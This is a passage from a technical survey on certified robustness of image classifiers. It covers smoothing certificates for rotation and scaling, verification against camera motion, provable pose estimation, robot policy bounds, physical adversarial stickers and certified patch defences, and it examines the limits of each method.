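To find $L$ for rotation, *TSS* sums $2\,d\,\Delta\,m$ over every pixel and colour channel, where $d$ is the pixel's distance from the centre, $\Delta$ is the largest difference between neighbouring source pixels along its path, and $m$ is the largest source value on that path. Pixels far from the centre or near sharp edges therefore contribute most. Padding could make a pixel's value jump as the image turns, so *TSS* blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This removes about a fifth of a square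 image.

The second set of angles can be very dense because it requires only comparisons between images, not runs of the network. *TSS* measured its effect on CIFAR10 for rotations of up to 10° combined with brightness changes of up to 10%. With 556 sampled angles and 200 further angles in each gap, the average limit $M$ was 0.131 and certified accuracy was 42.0%. With 2,000 further angles in each gap, $M$ fell to about 0.05 and certified accuracy rose to 70.2%, and the extra computation took about 20 seconds. The sampled images were the same in both cases, so the larger limit was mostly Lipschitz allowance, not real distance. Testing the network at all of those angles would have required running the vote about 1.1 million times instead of 556.

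Each vote can still take up to 10,000 noisy copies. To save time, *TSS* draws them in batches, moves to the next angle once the radius provably exceeds $M$, and stops working on the image at the first angle that fails. The chance of a false certificate doesn't grow with the number of angles, because every angle must pass, including at least one whose true radius is too small, and a valid test at the 0.1% level passes such an angle at most once in a thousand times.

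### What TSS certified

The table gives the results of *TSS* in percent, along with the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the pixel noise. The "attacked" columns show the accuracy of the smoothed classifier and of an ordinary network under the strongest attack tried.

| Allowed change | $\sigma$ | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
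| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 0.12 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 11.0 | 20 s |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 0.05 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 65.4 | 53 s |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±30° | 0.05 | 82.6 | 63.6 | 69.2 | 21.4 | 141 s |
| CIFAR10, scaling ±30% | 0.12 | 79.8 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 51.2 | 42 s |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 0.5 | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 2,358 s |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 0.5 | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 | 1,201 s |

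The 30.4% on ImageNet covers every angle between −30° and 30°, up to the 0.1% error probability. However, clean accuracy is much lower, at 46.2% for the smoothed classifier compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network. The two are about equally accurate under attack by rotation, and the ordinary network is 13 points better under attack by scaling. Someone who wanted accuracy and not a proof would therefore have little reason to use the smoothed classifier here. Worst-of-10 training had already reached 52.8% on ImageNet under the worst grid combination of a rotation and a shift.

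The smoothed classifier does better than the ordinary network once other changes are added to the rotation. With brightness changes of up to 20%, the ordinary network's accuracy under attack fell from 37.0% to 21.2%, while the smoothed classifier's fell only to 36.8%. Its certified accuracy was 26.8%. Adding a further pixel change with a Euclidean size of up to 0.05 lowered certified accuracy only slightly, to 26.6%. This last combination allows for an attacker who doesn't rotate the image precisely.

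The noise level explains much of the loss on ImageNet. With $\sigma=0.25$, clean accuracy was 55.6%, but certified accuracy was 9.8% because the certified radii were usually too small to cover the gaps between sampled images. With $\sigma=1$, the radii were larger, but clean accuracy fell to 32.2%, and certified accuracy was 20.0%. Large photographs need more noise because distances between images grow with the number of pixels. If the correct class wins 90% of the votes at $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.64. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, that radius allows a typical change of 0.0017 per value, which is less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 levels. A very small rotation can change an image by more than that.

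One advantage of sweeping is that the noise level doesn't limit the angle that can be certified. A vote over random shifts can't certify a shift of more than a few standard deviations, but a sweep can cover a wider range by sampling more angles. The CIFAR10 classifier trained for rotations of up to 30° still had a certified accuracy of 37.4% at 60°.

### Transformations without a usable formula

*TSS* needs a Lipschitz constant for each transformation, which someone has to derive from its formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, wanted to certify changes for which this is difficult, such as the blur of a rotating or zooming camera, an out-of-focus lens, or pixelation. They train a surrogate, a neural network that imitates the transformation, and give it the form

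$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big)$$

$F_1$ encodes the transformation parameters, $F_2$ encodes the image, and $H$ turns the sum of the two encodings into the transformed image.

This form restores some of the additivity that smoothing relies on. Suppose an attack $\xi$ has turned $x$ into $y_\xi=\tau(\xi,x)$. Applying a second change $\theta$ gives $H(F_1(\theta)+F_2(y_\xi))$. If $F_1$ is linear and the encoding $F_2(y_\xi)$ changes with $\xi$ exactly as $F_1(\xi)$ does, the two changes add. In general there is a mismatch, which Hao and colleagues handle with a second kind of noise.

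The smoothed classifier therefore votes over noise on the parameters, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and noise on the encoding, with standard deviation $\sigma_2$. With $F_1(\theta)=A_1\theta+b_1$, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{1}{2M^*}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),\qquad M^*=\max_\xi\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\Big\|\frac{\partial F_2(y_\xi)}{\partial \xi}-A_1\Big\|_2^2}$$

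The norm on the right measures the mismatch. If it is zero, $M^*$ is $1/\sigma_1$ and the formula reduces to the one for brightness. For example, if $\sigma_1=0.5$, $\sigma_2=0.1$ and the correct class wins 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.64 with no mismatch, 0.57 with a mismatch of 0.1, and 0.13 with a mismatch of 1. With more noise on the encoding, the radius would shrink less, but the images would be harder to classify.

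The table gives the certified accuracies in percent. Each transformation has its own scale of strength, so the limits can't be compared between rows.

| Transformation | Limit on strength | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 10 | 95.9 | 39.7 | 45.0 |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 89.2 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Zoom blur | 0.5 | 93.9 | 44.6 | – |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 87.1 | 45.3 | 49.2 |

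No earlier method in the comparison could certify these changes. The certified accuracies are close to the accuracies under attack, though an ordinary network's accuracy was only 9 to 12 points lower under the same attacks.

The proof covers the surrogate, and extending it to the real transformation requires two assumptions. The first is that the surrogate's error is small for every image and every parameter in the range. Hao and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's output is always within a small enough distance $\varepsilon$ of the true image, the radius for the real transformation is more than $R(1-A\varepsilon)$, where $A$ depends on the surrogate but not on the classifier. They state that their results include this correction. But training on examples makes the error small on average without guaranteeing that it stays below $\varepsilon$ everywhere. The same gap arose when *veriFIRE*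 replaced a camera manufacturer's blur model with a neural network.

The second assumption is that $M^*$ is correct. Hao and colleagues find it by evaluating the expression at many parameter values, using an iterative search for the norm at each. This may underestimate the maximum, making $M^*$ too small and the radius too large. *TSS* guards against this for rotation by adding a Lipschitz allowance between its samples. Interval bounds on the surrogate's derivatives could in principle do the same here, but the radii would probably be smaller.

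### How the methods compare

Hao and colleagues also compared GSmooth with earlier methods on rotation and scaling, using many of the figures from *TSS* but listing some of them for different ranges. Their table gives DeepG's 85.8% on MNIST for rotations of up to 50°, but *TSS* gives it for 30°. The figure is still a valid upper limit at 50°, because widening the range can only lower certified accuracy. They also list 49.37% as an upper limit for Semantify-NN on CIFAR10 at 10°, but *TSS* gives it for 30°. That limit follows from an average certified angle of 14.8°, because at most 14.8/30 of the images can then have a certified angle of 30° or more. The same argument gives no limit at 10°.

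The table below gives certified accuracy in percent for the ranges in *TSS*. DeepG and intervals give deterministic guarantees, while the other three depend on random samples.

| Allowed change | *TSS* | Hao and colleagues | DistSPT | DeepG | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82 | at most 85.8 | at most 6.0 |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 70.6 | 65.6 | 37 | 62.5 | 20.2 |
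| CIFAR10, rotation ±30° | 63.6 | – | 22 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, scaling ±30% | 97.2 | 95.9 | – | 85.0 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR10, scaling ±30% | 58.8 | 54.3 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The DistSPT figures are less certain than the others. Hao and colleagues report at most 76% and 34% for the first two rows, in a column that combines distributional and individual methods.

*TSS* beats GSmooth in every row where both have a result, and Hao and colleagues suggest that the reason is the Lipschitz bound *TSS* derives specifically for rotation. Both used 110-layer networks on CIFAR10, so this comparison is fairly even. The comparison with DeepG is not, because *TSS* ran DeepG on the much smaller networks that came with DeepG's code. For CIFAR10 rotations of up to 10°, the lead of *TSS* over DeepG comes from a more accurate network, not a tighter proof. DeepG originally certified 65 of the 74 images that its network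 classified correctly, or 88%. *TSS* classified 83.2% of images correctly and certified 70.6%, which is 85% of those it classified correctly.

At 30° the gap is far too large for that explanation. It may partly reflect the training of DeepG's network, since DeepG's published results for CIFAR10 rotations stop at 10°. *TSS* also limited DeepG to roughly 1,000 seconds per image. Super-DeepG has since cut the computation time considerably. It certified 65% of CIFAR10 images at 10° in 7.6 seconds each, with no error probability, while *TSS* took 53 seconds on different hardware. Super-DeepG was tested on only 100 images, so the difference between 65% and 70.6% is within the sampling error.

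Smoothing keeps its advantage on large photographs. *TSS*, which uses smoothing, certified 30.4% of full-size ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 30°, taking 39 minutes per photograph. Super-DeepG certified 18% of the small TinyImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 5°.

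## Do the guarantees extend to a moving camera?

The certificates for rotation, scaling and shifts cover changes to a finished photograph. A moving camera takes a new photograph, and only a few camera movements have the same effect as transforming the old one. Rolling the camera about its line of sight rotates the picture, so a certificate for rotation covers it, except at the corners. Turning the camera to one side or moving it forward changes the picture in ways that no rotation, shift or uniform scaling can reproduce.

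### Depth, occlusion and new content

In the standard pinhole camera model, a point at sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ appears at $(fX/Z,\,fY/Z)$ from the image centre, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves sideways by $s$, the point moves by $fs/Z$ in the image. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a 10 cm movement shifts an object 2 m away by 25 pixels and one 20 m away by 2.5 pixels.

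When the camera changes position, near objects shift against the background, covering some of it and uncovering other parts. New scenery also enters at the edge of the frame. The first photograph doesn't contain the uncovered background or the new scenery, so no formula can compute the second photograph from the first alone.

Turning the camera about its own centre is simpler. Every line of sight still starts from the same point, so near and far objects stay aligned and nothing hidden behind them comes into view. The only new content is a strip at the edge of the frame.

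### Two views of a flat surface

Depth causes no trouble if the whole scene lies on one flat surface in a known position, such as a traffic sign or a runway. The mapping between two views of such a surface is a homography, and Durand and colleagues use it to verify networks against camera movement. A point at $p_0=(u_0,v_0,1)$ in the first picture appears in the second at $Hp_0$, divided by its third entry, where

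$$H=K\Big(R-\frac{t\,n^{T}}{d}\Big)K_0^{-1}$$

- $K_0$ and $K$ are the matrices of the first and second camera. Each contains the focal length and the position of the image centre, and converts directions in space into pixel positions.
- $R$ and $t$ are the rotation and translation that convert a point's coordinates from the first camera's frame to the second's.
- $n$ and $d$ describe the surface, which consists of all points $X$ with $n^{T}X+d=0$ in the first camera's coordinates. The vector $n$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the surface, and the size of $d$ is the surface's distance from the camera.

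The formula comes from writing the point $X$ in the second camera's coordinates, where it is $RX+t$. On the surface, $-n^{T}X/d$ equals 1, so multiplying $t$ by it changes nothing, and $RX+t$ becomes $(R-tn^{T}/d)X$. If the camera only turns, $t$ is zero and the formula reduces to $KRK_0^{-1}$. This doesn't depend on the surface, so a certificate for pure rotation about the camera's centre doesn't require a flat scene.

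For a sideways turn (yaw) by an angle $\psi$, let $a$ and $b$ be a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the image centre $(x_c,y_c)$. Its source position in the original picture is

$$u_0=x_c+f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+a\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-a\sin\psi},\qquad v_0=y_c+\frac{f\,b}{f\cos\psi-a\sin\psi}$$

If a camera with a focal length of 50 pixels turns by 5°, the central pixel of the new image takes its value from a point 4.4 pixels to the right in the original. The horizontal shift is 5.7 pixels for a pixel 25 to the right of the centre and 5.2 pixels for one 25 to the left. The picture also becomes about 5% shorter on the right and 4% taller on the left, so a square sign becomes a trapezium.

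Durand and colleagues also work out how the image changes when a level camera moves above flat ground. Moving the camera sideways shears the image, because the ground at the bottom of the frame is nearest and shifts the most. Raising it stretches the image vertically. Moving it forward expands the near ground faster than the far ground, so the effect differs from zooming in.

### Bounding each pixel

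The inverse homography gives each pixel's source position, and bilinear interpolation gives its value. As with image rotation, this value is a curved, kinked function of the camera's movement. Durand and colleagues enclose it with the piecewise-linear bounds of Batten and colleagues, but allow each bound up to two bends instead of one.

To prove that the bounds hold between the sampled movements, they need a limit on the slope of the curve. If $G(\kappa)$ is the pixel's value after a movement $\kappa$, and $I$ is the interpolated original picture, then

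$$\Big|\frac{dG}{d\kappa}\Big|\le\Big|\frac{\partial I}{\partial u}\Big|\Big|\frac{du_0}{d\kappa}\Big|+\Big|\frac{\partial I}{\partial v}\Big|\Big|\frac{dv_0}{d\kappa}\Big|$$

Unlike image rotation, the homography involves a division. At the angle where $f\cos\psi=a\sin\psi$, the denominator is zero and the source position goes to infinity. In the experiments, this happened only at turns between 72° and 90°, far outside the certified ranges. Within a range that avoids these angles, each source coordinate moves fastest at one end, so evaluating its speed at both ends gives the limit.

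The certificate relies on the assumptions that the relevant part of the scene is flat, nothing blocks the view of it, the camera doesn't lie in that plane, and the lens distortion is known so that software can remove it first.

Their code is also faster than their reimplementation of the earlier method. For ordinary image rotations of up to 5°, it bounded a CIFAR10 image in 99 seconds, compared with 910 for the reimplementation. At 20°, its enclosures were up to 7% tighter.

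### How many images could they certify?

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the VNN-COMP competition on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down), 0° to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
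| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |
| Timeouts over all movements | 0 | 2 | 178 |

The translation rows are hard to interpret. They appear to treat each picture as lying flat on the ground, since the paper describes the sideways movement as a shear. If the camera faced an upright traffic sign, moving it sideways would shift the sign in the image without shearing it. The effect of a one-metre movement also depends on the camera's assumed height, so these distances don't carry over directly to a real vehicle.

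Their case study, which is closer to practice, concerns a classifier that reports whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. The network was simple and was trained without any robustness objective on LARD, a dataset of runway images from landing approaches. They certified 16% of the test images for camera translations of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. Elboher and colleagues certified far larger shares for brightness changes on their taxiing classifier, but they used a different network, and brightness changes can be encoded exactly.

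### Why an uncertified image isn't always a failure

The low percentages alone don't establish that the networks are vulnerable to camera movement, although Durand and colleagues take them as evidence of it. For traffic signs, 178 of the 600 queries timed out without an answer. Where the verifier did find a misclassified image inside the enclosure, it may be one that no camera position can produce. Confirming a failure requires computing the image at a specific camera position and running the network on it.

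The certified share also falls as the range widens. On MNIST, it was 76% for yaw at 1°, 57% at 3°, 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Each result comes from a single enclosure of the whole range. Splitting the 5° range into 1° pieces could raise the 25%, but not above 76%, because the proof would still have to cover the first 1°. Super-DeepG gained a lot from narrow pieces on image rotation, and Durand and colleagues recommend splitting for large movements.

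The runway result for translation also looks more like a limit of the proof than a fault in the classifier. If a camera is 100 m above the ground, moving it 10 cm sideways shifts a point 100 pixels below the horizon by only 0.1 pixels. Such a small shift would be unlikely to flip the prediction on most images. Turning the camera by 1° shifts the image by about 3.5 pixels at a focal length of 200 pixels, so real failures are more plausible for rotation.

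When a real camera turns, new scenery enters at the edge of the frame, but in an image warped by a homography, a padding rule has to fill that strip. For CIFAR10 and yaw of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images with black padding and 42% with mirrored or repeated borders. At 5°, they certified 7% to 9% with every rule. Black edges don't explain the zeros in the traffic-sign results, which were the same with mirrored borders.

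None of these rules reproduces the real scenery beside the frame, so the certificate doesn't cover it. One remedy would be to start from a wider photograph and crop it after the transformation, so that every source position falls on recorded pixels. Another would be to let the pixels in the new strip take any value, which would cover all possible scenery but make the proof much harder.

### Scenes with depth

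If a scene isn't flat, one photograph doesn't contain enough information to compute the view from a new camera position. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a dense point cloud, a large set of coloured points with known positions in space. Software projects the points onto the new image and keeps the one nearest to the camera at each pixel, which reproduces parallax and occlusion wherever the cloud is complete.

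Camera motion smoothing is randomized smoothing with noise added to the camera's position or angle. Each picture in the vote is rendered directly from the point cloud, so two movements along the same axis add exactly, without the double interpolation that complicates image rotation. The radius formula for brightness therefore applies, with the radius as a distance in metres. For example, if the correct class gets 90% of the votes, certifying a movement of 0.1 m requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08 m.

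Hu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 81.7% for camera movements of up to 0.1 m forwards or backwards on MetaRoom, their dataset of simulated indoor scenes. They also tried the method on a robot arm carrying a camera. The 81.7% figure is hard to compare with the homography results because the scenes, networks and movements differ.

Projecting a new picture for every random camera position takes a lot of computation. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024), from the same group, adds noise to the pixels instead of the camera's position, so noisy copies of one projected picture can replace many separate projections. The certified pixel radius has to cover the gaps between projected camera positions, much as it covers the gaps between rotation angles in *TSS*. Hu and colleagues report about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected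 frames.

The need for a point cloud limits where either method is useful. A warehouse robot may have a complete map of its building, but a car on an unfamiliar road does not. Even a detailed cloud leaves out people and objects that arrived after the scan. A cloud recorded from a single viewpoint is also missing whatever was hidden behind nearer objects, and a moving camera would uncover those parts.

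*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) replaces the vote with deterministic verification, to rule out the false certificates that smoothing occasionally issues. It still needs the dense point cloud, and deterministic verification works at a much smaller scale. The MetaRoom benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses networks with four and six convolutional layers on images of 32 × 56 pixels. Its example ranges are 0.00001 m for translation and 0.00025° for rotation. Covering movements of up to 0.1 m either way along one axis would take 10,000 translation ranges of that size.

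### Proving where the camera is

An aircraft or robot often needs its own position more than a label for the picture. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes a set of camera poses (three position coordinates and three angles each) that provably contains the true one. The method has no neural network to verify. It needs a target of known shape, such as a road sign or runway marking, though it can allow for some uncertainty in that shape. It also needs a black-and-white picture of the target from an event-based camera, a sensor that responds to changes in brightness and picks up edges well.

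The method has a slow stage in advance and a fast stage when a picture arrives:

1. In advance, it divides the possible poses into thousands of six-dimensional boxes. For each box it computes every pixel that the target could cover from any pose in the box.
2. When a picture arrives, it discards the boxes that can't explain the picture within the allowed noise.
3. It trims the remaining boxes by checking where the target's corners can lie.

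For the last step, write a pose in a box as $\alpha$, six numbers between −1 and 1. A corner's position in the picture is then

$$v=o+G\alpha+e$$

where $o$ and $G$ are known and $e$ is an error with a proven limit. Suppose the picture shows that the corner lies in a region $Av\le b$. Every possible pose then satisfies $AG\alpha\le b-Ao+r$, where $r$ allows for the largest possible error. Each corner adds constraints of this kind, and the true pose must satisfy them all.

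The farther a camera is from an object, the less precisely its distance can be estimated from an image. With a focal length of 250 pixels, a marking 20 m wide spans 100 pixels from 50 m away, and an uncertainty of one pixel either way means the distance could be anywhere from 49.5 to 50.5 m. From 350 m, the marking spans about 14 pixels, and the same uncertainty gives a range of 333 to 385 m.

Ladner and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated landing poses for each of three runway markings, and on 138 real pictures of a slow-moving-vehicle sign, with the true poses measured by a motion-capture system. The computed set contained the true pose every time.

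| Target | Share of the pose space left | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Runway number "30", simulated | 0.16% | 2.8 s |
| Runway letter "R", simulated | 0.30% | 2.1 s |
| Runway stripes, simulated | 0.64% | 2.1 s |
| Road sign, unprocessed pictures | 5.54% | 3.4 s |
| Road sign, after noise removal | 1.17% | 2.1 s |

These percentages overstate the precision because they measure volume in six dimensions. If the space shrank equally in every dimension, a region with 0.16% of the volume would still span 34% of each original range, and one with 1.17% would span 48%. Some directions will be much tighter than others, and a controller needs the limits on each coordinate rather than the volume.

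The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the noise. For the real pictures, Ladner and colleagues allowed up to 1% of the pixels to be wrong, a limit they chose by looking at the data, and assumed that noise never erases pixels along the target's edges. Fog or a partly hidden sign could break either assumption, and the computed set might then miss the true pose.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) takes a related approach with a learned pose estimator. It represents the camera and a flat target as a network whose weights come from the geometry rather than training. This makes it possible to prove a bound on the estimator's error, again for a known target and a limited number of wrong pixels.

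### Robots that act on what the camera sees

A fixed camera above a robot's workspace can drift slightly as its mount loosens or warms up. The robot's policy, the network that turns pictures into movements, may then output different actions for the same scene. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* bounds how much the actions change when the camera turns by up to 1° about each of three axes and moves by up to 1 mm along each.

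Computing bounds through the whole policy for a set of images would give very loose results, because the part that processes images is a large network. The method therefore keeps that part fixed and compresses its output to 32 numbers. During training, it puts a box around those numbers, computes bounds on the resulting actions through the small remaining network, and penalises wide bounds.

The final guarantee comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. For each of 200 starting situations in a simulator, the researchers drew one random camera pose and recorded the largest change in any action over 16 moments of the task. With the changes sorted from smallest to largest, the limit $q$ is number

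$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

in the list. For $n=200$ and an error rate $\alpha$ of 1%, $k$ is 199, so $q$ is the second-largest change. For a new situation and a new random pose from the same distributions, the change stays within $q$ with a probability of at least 99%.

The main test was to put a bowl in a drawer and close it. The table gives the median limit over three training runs, in the units of the robot's commands.

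| Training | 99% limit on the change in action |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.191 |
| Penalty for disagreement between camera views | 0.201 |
| Adversarial training inside the box | 0.138 |
| Bounds on the whole box | 0.111 |

Training on bounds reduced the limit by about half, and in a separate check the three policies still completed the task in 86% to 98% of runs. The results were less convincing across ten tasks. Only three of the policies trained on bounds succeeded in at least 85% of runs both with and without camera changes, compared with one of those trained with ordinary image augmentation.

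The 99% figure applies to random poses, not to the worst pose. The chance that all six camera offsets exceed 90% of their limits at once is one in a million, so 200 draws will almost certainly miss the corners of the range, where the picture changes most. The figure also doesn't cover a camera that slowly sags in one direction, because its pose isn't a new random draw for each task. The proven bounds on the small network don't cover every allowed camera pose either, because nobody has proved that all of these poses keep the 32 numbers inside the training box. In the tests, the box contained them in 76% to 100% of situations, depending on the training run.

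The limit also comes from comparing actions at the same recorded moments, with only the camera moved. In operation, a slightly different action leads to a slightly different scene, and the next picture reflects both the moved camera and the changed scene. Small deviations could therefore add up over a task, and the 99% limit doesn't bound their total.

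## Do the guarantees cover attacks on physical objects?

An attacker can change an object itself, for example by putting printed stickers on a stop sign, which a camera then photographs from many distances and angles. A certificate for rotation or brightness covers only transformed versions of one photo, so a certificate for a photo of the clean sign doesn't cover photos of the altered one.

### Patterns that work from many angles

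Early attacks on image classifiers altered the pixels of a single picture. They often stopped working when someone printed the picture and photographed it from a different angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame this with a method they call expectation over transformation. It looks for one altered image $x'$ that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class $y_t$ on average over random viewing conditions $\theta$:

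$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb E_{\theta}\Big[\log P\big(y_t\mid T(x',\theta)\big)-\lambda\,d\big(T(x',\theta),\,T(x,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

$P$ is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class, $d$ measures how different the altered image looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. Random augmentation during training also averages over transformations, but it adjusts the network instead of the image.

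For solid objects, $T$ renders a three-dimensional model from a random viewpoint, and $x'$ is the colouring of its surface. Athalye and colleagues also varied the lighting, camera noise and printing errors. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with patterns meant to make the network classify them as a rifle and an espresso, respectively. In 100 photographs of each object, the network gave the attacker's label for 82% of the turtle pictures and 59% of the baseball pictures. It gave the correct label for 2% of the turtle pictures and 10% of the baseball pictures. The network always classified unaltered prints of the same objects correctly.

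*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports similar results for black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The network gave the attacker's label to every laboratory image and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. However, *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a test in which these stickers did not fool the best object detectors of the time, so a pattern designed for one network may fail against another.

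### A valid certificate for the wrong label

Let $f$ now stand for the predicted class. A certificate for the photograph $x$ proves that

$$f\big(T(x,\theta)\big)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in B$$

The attacker instead replaces $x$ with $x'$ and tries to make $f(T(x',\theta))=y_t$ for as many $\theta$ as possible. A guarantee for $x$ can still hold when this attack succeeds, because $x'$ is a different photograph.

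Suppose a verifier checks images of a clean stop sign and one with stickers for rotations of up to 10° either way. It tests every whole degree, and the predicted class's lead has a proven Lipschitz constant of 1 per degree, so at any angle in between, the lead can be at most 0.5 below its value at the nearest tested angle.

| Photograph | Predicted class | Smallest lead tested | Guaranteed lead |
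|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | stop | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Sign with stickers | speed limit | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both guaranteed leads are positive, so both certificates are valid. The second proves that the network misreads the altered sign at every angle in the range. The first doesn't cover the altered sign, because no rotation of the clean photograph adds stickers.

A pattern that works from 82% of viewpoints would not get such a certificate over the full range, because the certificate requires the same prediction at every angle. Randomized smoothing is more vulnerable because it certifies the class that wins a vote over random transformations, and expectation over transformation increases the wrong class's share of nearly the same vote. If stickers make the base classifier answer "speed limit" on 96% of randomly brightened copies, the radius formula certifies that wrong answer for every brightness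 offset up to $1.75\sigma$.

Published certified accuracies don't include such cases, because researchers know the correct label of every test image and count only correct predictions. When a network is in use, nobody supplies the correct label, so a verifier can only check whether the prediction stays the same.

### Constancy and correctness

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users may take a certificate as evidence that an image is safe. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class. If the current prediction is wrong, the network may classify that nearest image correctly. Their main theorem is that both correct and incorrect predictions can have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show whether anyone has attacked the image.

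Their example is a classifier that gives the same class with probability 0.75 for every image. Randomized smoothing certifies all its predictions, with a radius of at least $0.67\sigma$. If there are ten equally common classes, 90% of these predictions are wrong.

Certified networks can mislabel an attacked image and still certify it with a large radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrates this with images whose changes are large but inconspicuous. The certificates are mathematically valid, because they cover the neighbourhood of the attacked image, not that of the original. Attacked images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, so one might expect them to receive smaller certificates, but Cullen and colleagues regard this as a rule of thumb with no theory behind it.

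Certificates can even help an attacker, because they reveal which changes to an image won't cause a misclassification. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues used this information in an attack that found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

They also accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but reply that people who believe in a guarantee may neglect other defences. They say this prediction about users' behaviour still needs study.

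A stronger reply is that a certificate does establish correctness under two additional assumptions. Suppose a system receives an image $\hat x$ that someone may have altered, and never sees the clean image $x$. The first assumption is that the certificate covers the alteration, so that $x$ is among the images for which the prediction provably stays the same. The second is that the network classifies $x$ correctly. The network then gives $\hat x$ the same correct answer, whether or not anyone attacked the image. Fischer and colleagues use similar reasoning to certify predictions for photographs that arrive already rotated.

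This reply doesn't work for the rotation certificate of the altered stop sign, because the clean sign isn't a rotated version of the altered one. For it to work, the certificate would have to cover every sticker the attacker could have applied.

### Hiding every possible patch

Certified patch defences cover attacks that replace all the pixels in one region of the image with any values. The region can be anywhere, but its size is limited. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the correct label despite the patch, from certified detection, which guarantees only a warning. A system that relies on warnings often has to use a fallback.

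Many of these defences cover part of the image with a blank rectangle, or mask. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the set of masks must include one that hides it completely, wherever it is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and the mask is $m$ pixels wide, the mask hides the patch whenever the patch's centre lies within a central strip $m-p$ pixels wide. An image $L$ pixels wide therefore needs

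$$\left\lceil\frac{L}{m-p}\right\rceil$$

mask positions in each direction. For an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch and 64-pixel masks, that is 7 in each direction, or 49 masks in total.

PatchCleanser, a recovery defence from 2022, applies two masks at a time. It certifies a clean photograph if the network gives the correct label $y$ under every pair of masks. When a possibly patched version arrives, it looks for a first mask after which the label stays the same whatever second mask it adds, and returns that label. This always works for a certified photograph:

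- A suitable first mask exists, because one of the masks hides the whole patch. The rest of the picture is unaltered, so the label is $y$ and stays $y$ under any second mask.
- A wrong label can't pass the test. Whatever the first mask, one of the second masks hides the patch, and the label then becomes $y$.

Checking pairs takes a lot of computation. With 49 masks there are 1,225 different masked images, counting those with only one mask.

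*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses single masks instead, placed so that $k$ of them hide any given patch. The network classifies each masked copy of the image. If the predictions differ and some class has exactly $k$ votes, CertMask returns that class, on the assumption that those votes come from the copies in which the patch is hidden. Otherwise it returns the class with the most votes. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% with a vision transformer, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

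CertMask's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch position, but not that the vote returns the correct class. Suppose 6 of 100 masks hide the patch, and the patch fools the network on 93 of the other 94 copies. The correct class then gets 7 votes instead of exactly 6, so CertMask returns the wrong class, which gets 93. CertMask's 75.5% therefore has weaker support than PatchCleanser's 62.1%, which follows from the argument above.

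All these methods assume that patches are limited in size, and usually that there is only one. The patch can have any shape that fits inside the allowed rectangle. Several stickers spread across a sign count as one patch only if a single rectangle of that size contains them all. The turtle's pattern covered its entire surface, so a mask that hid the pattern would also hide the turtle. Lyu and colleagues leave patches of unknown size to future work.

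### When the photograph may already contain a patch

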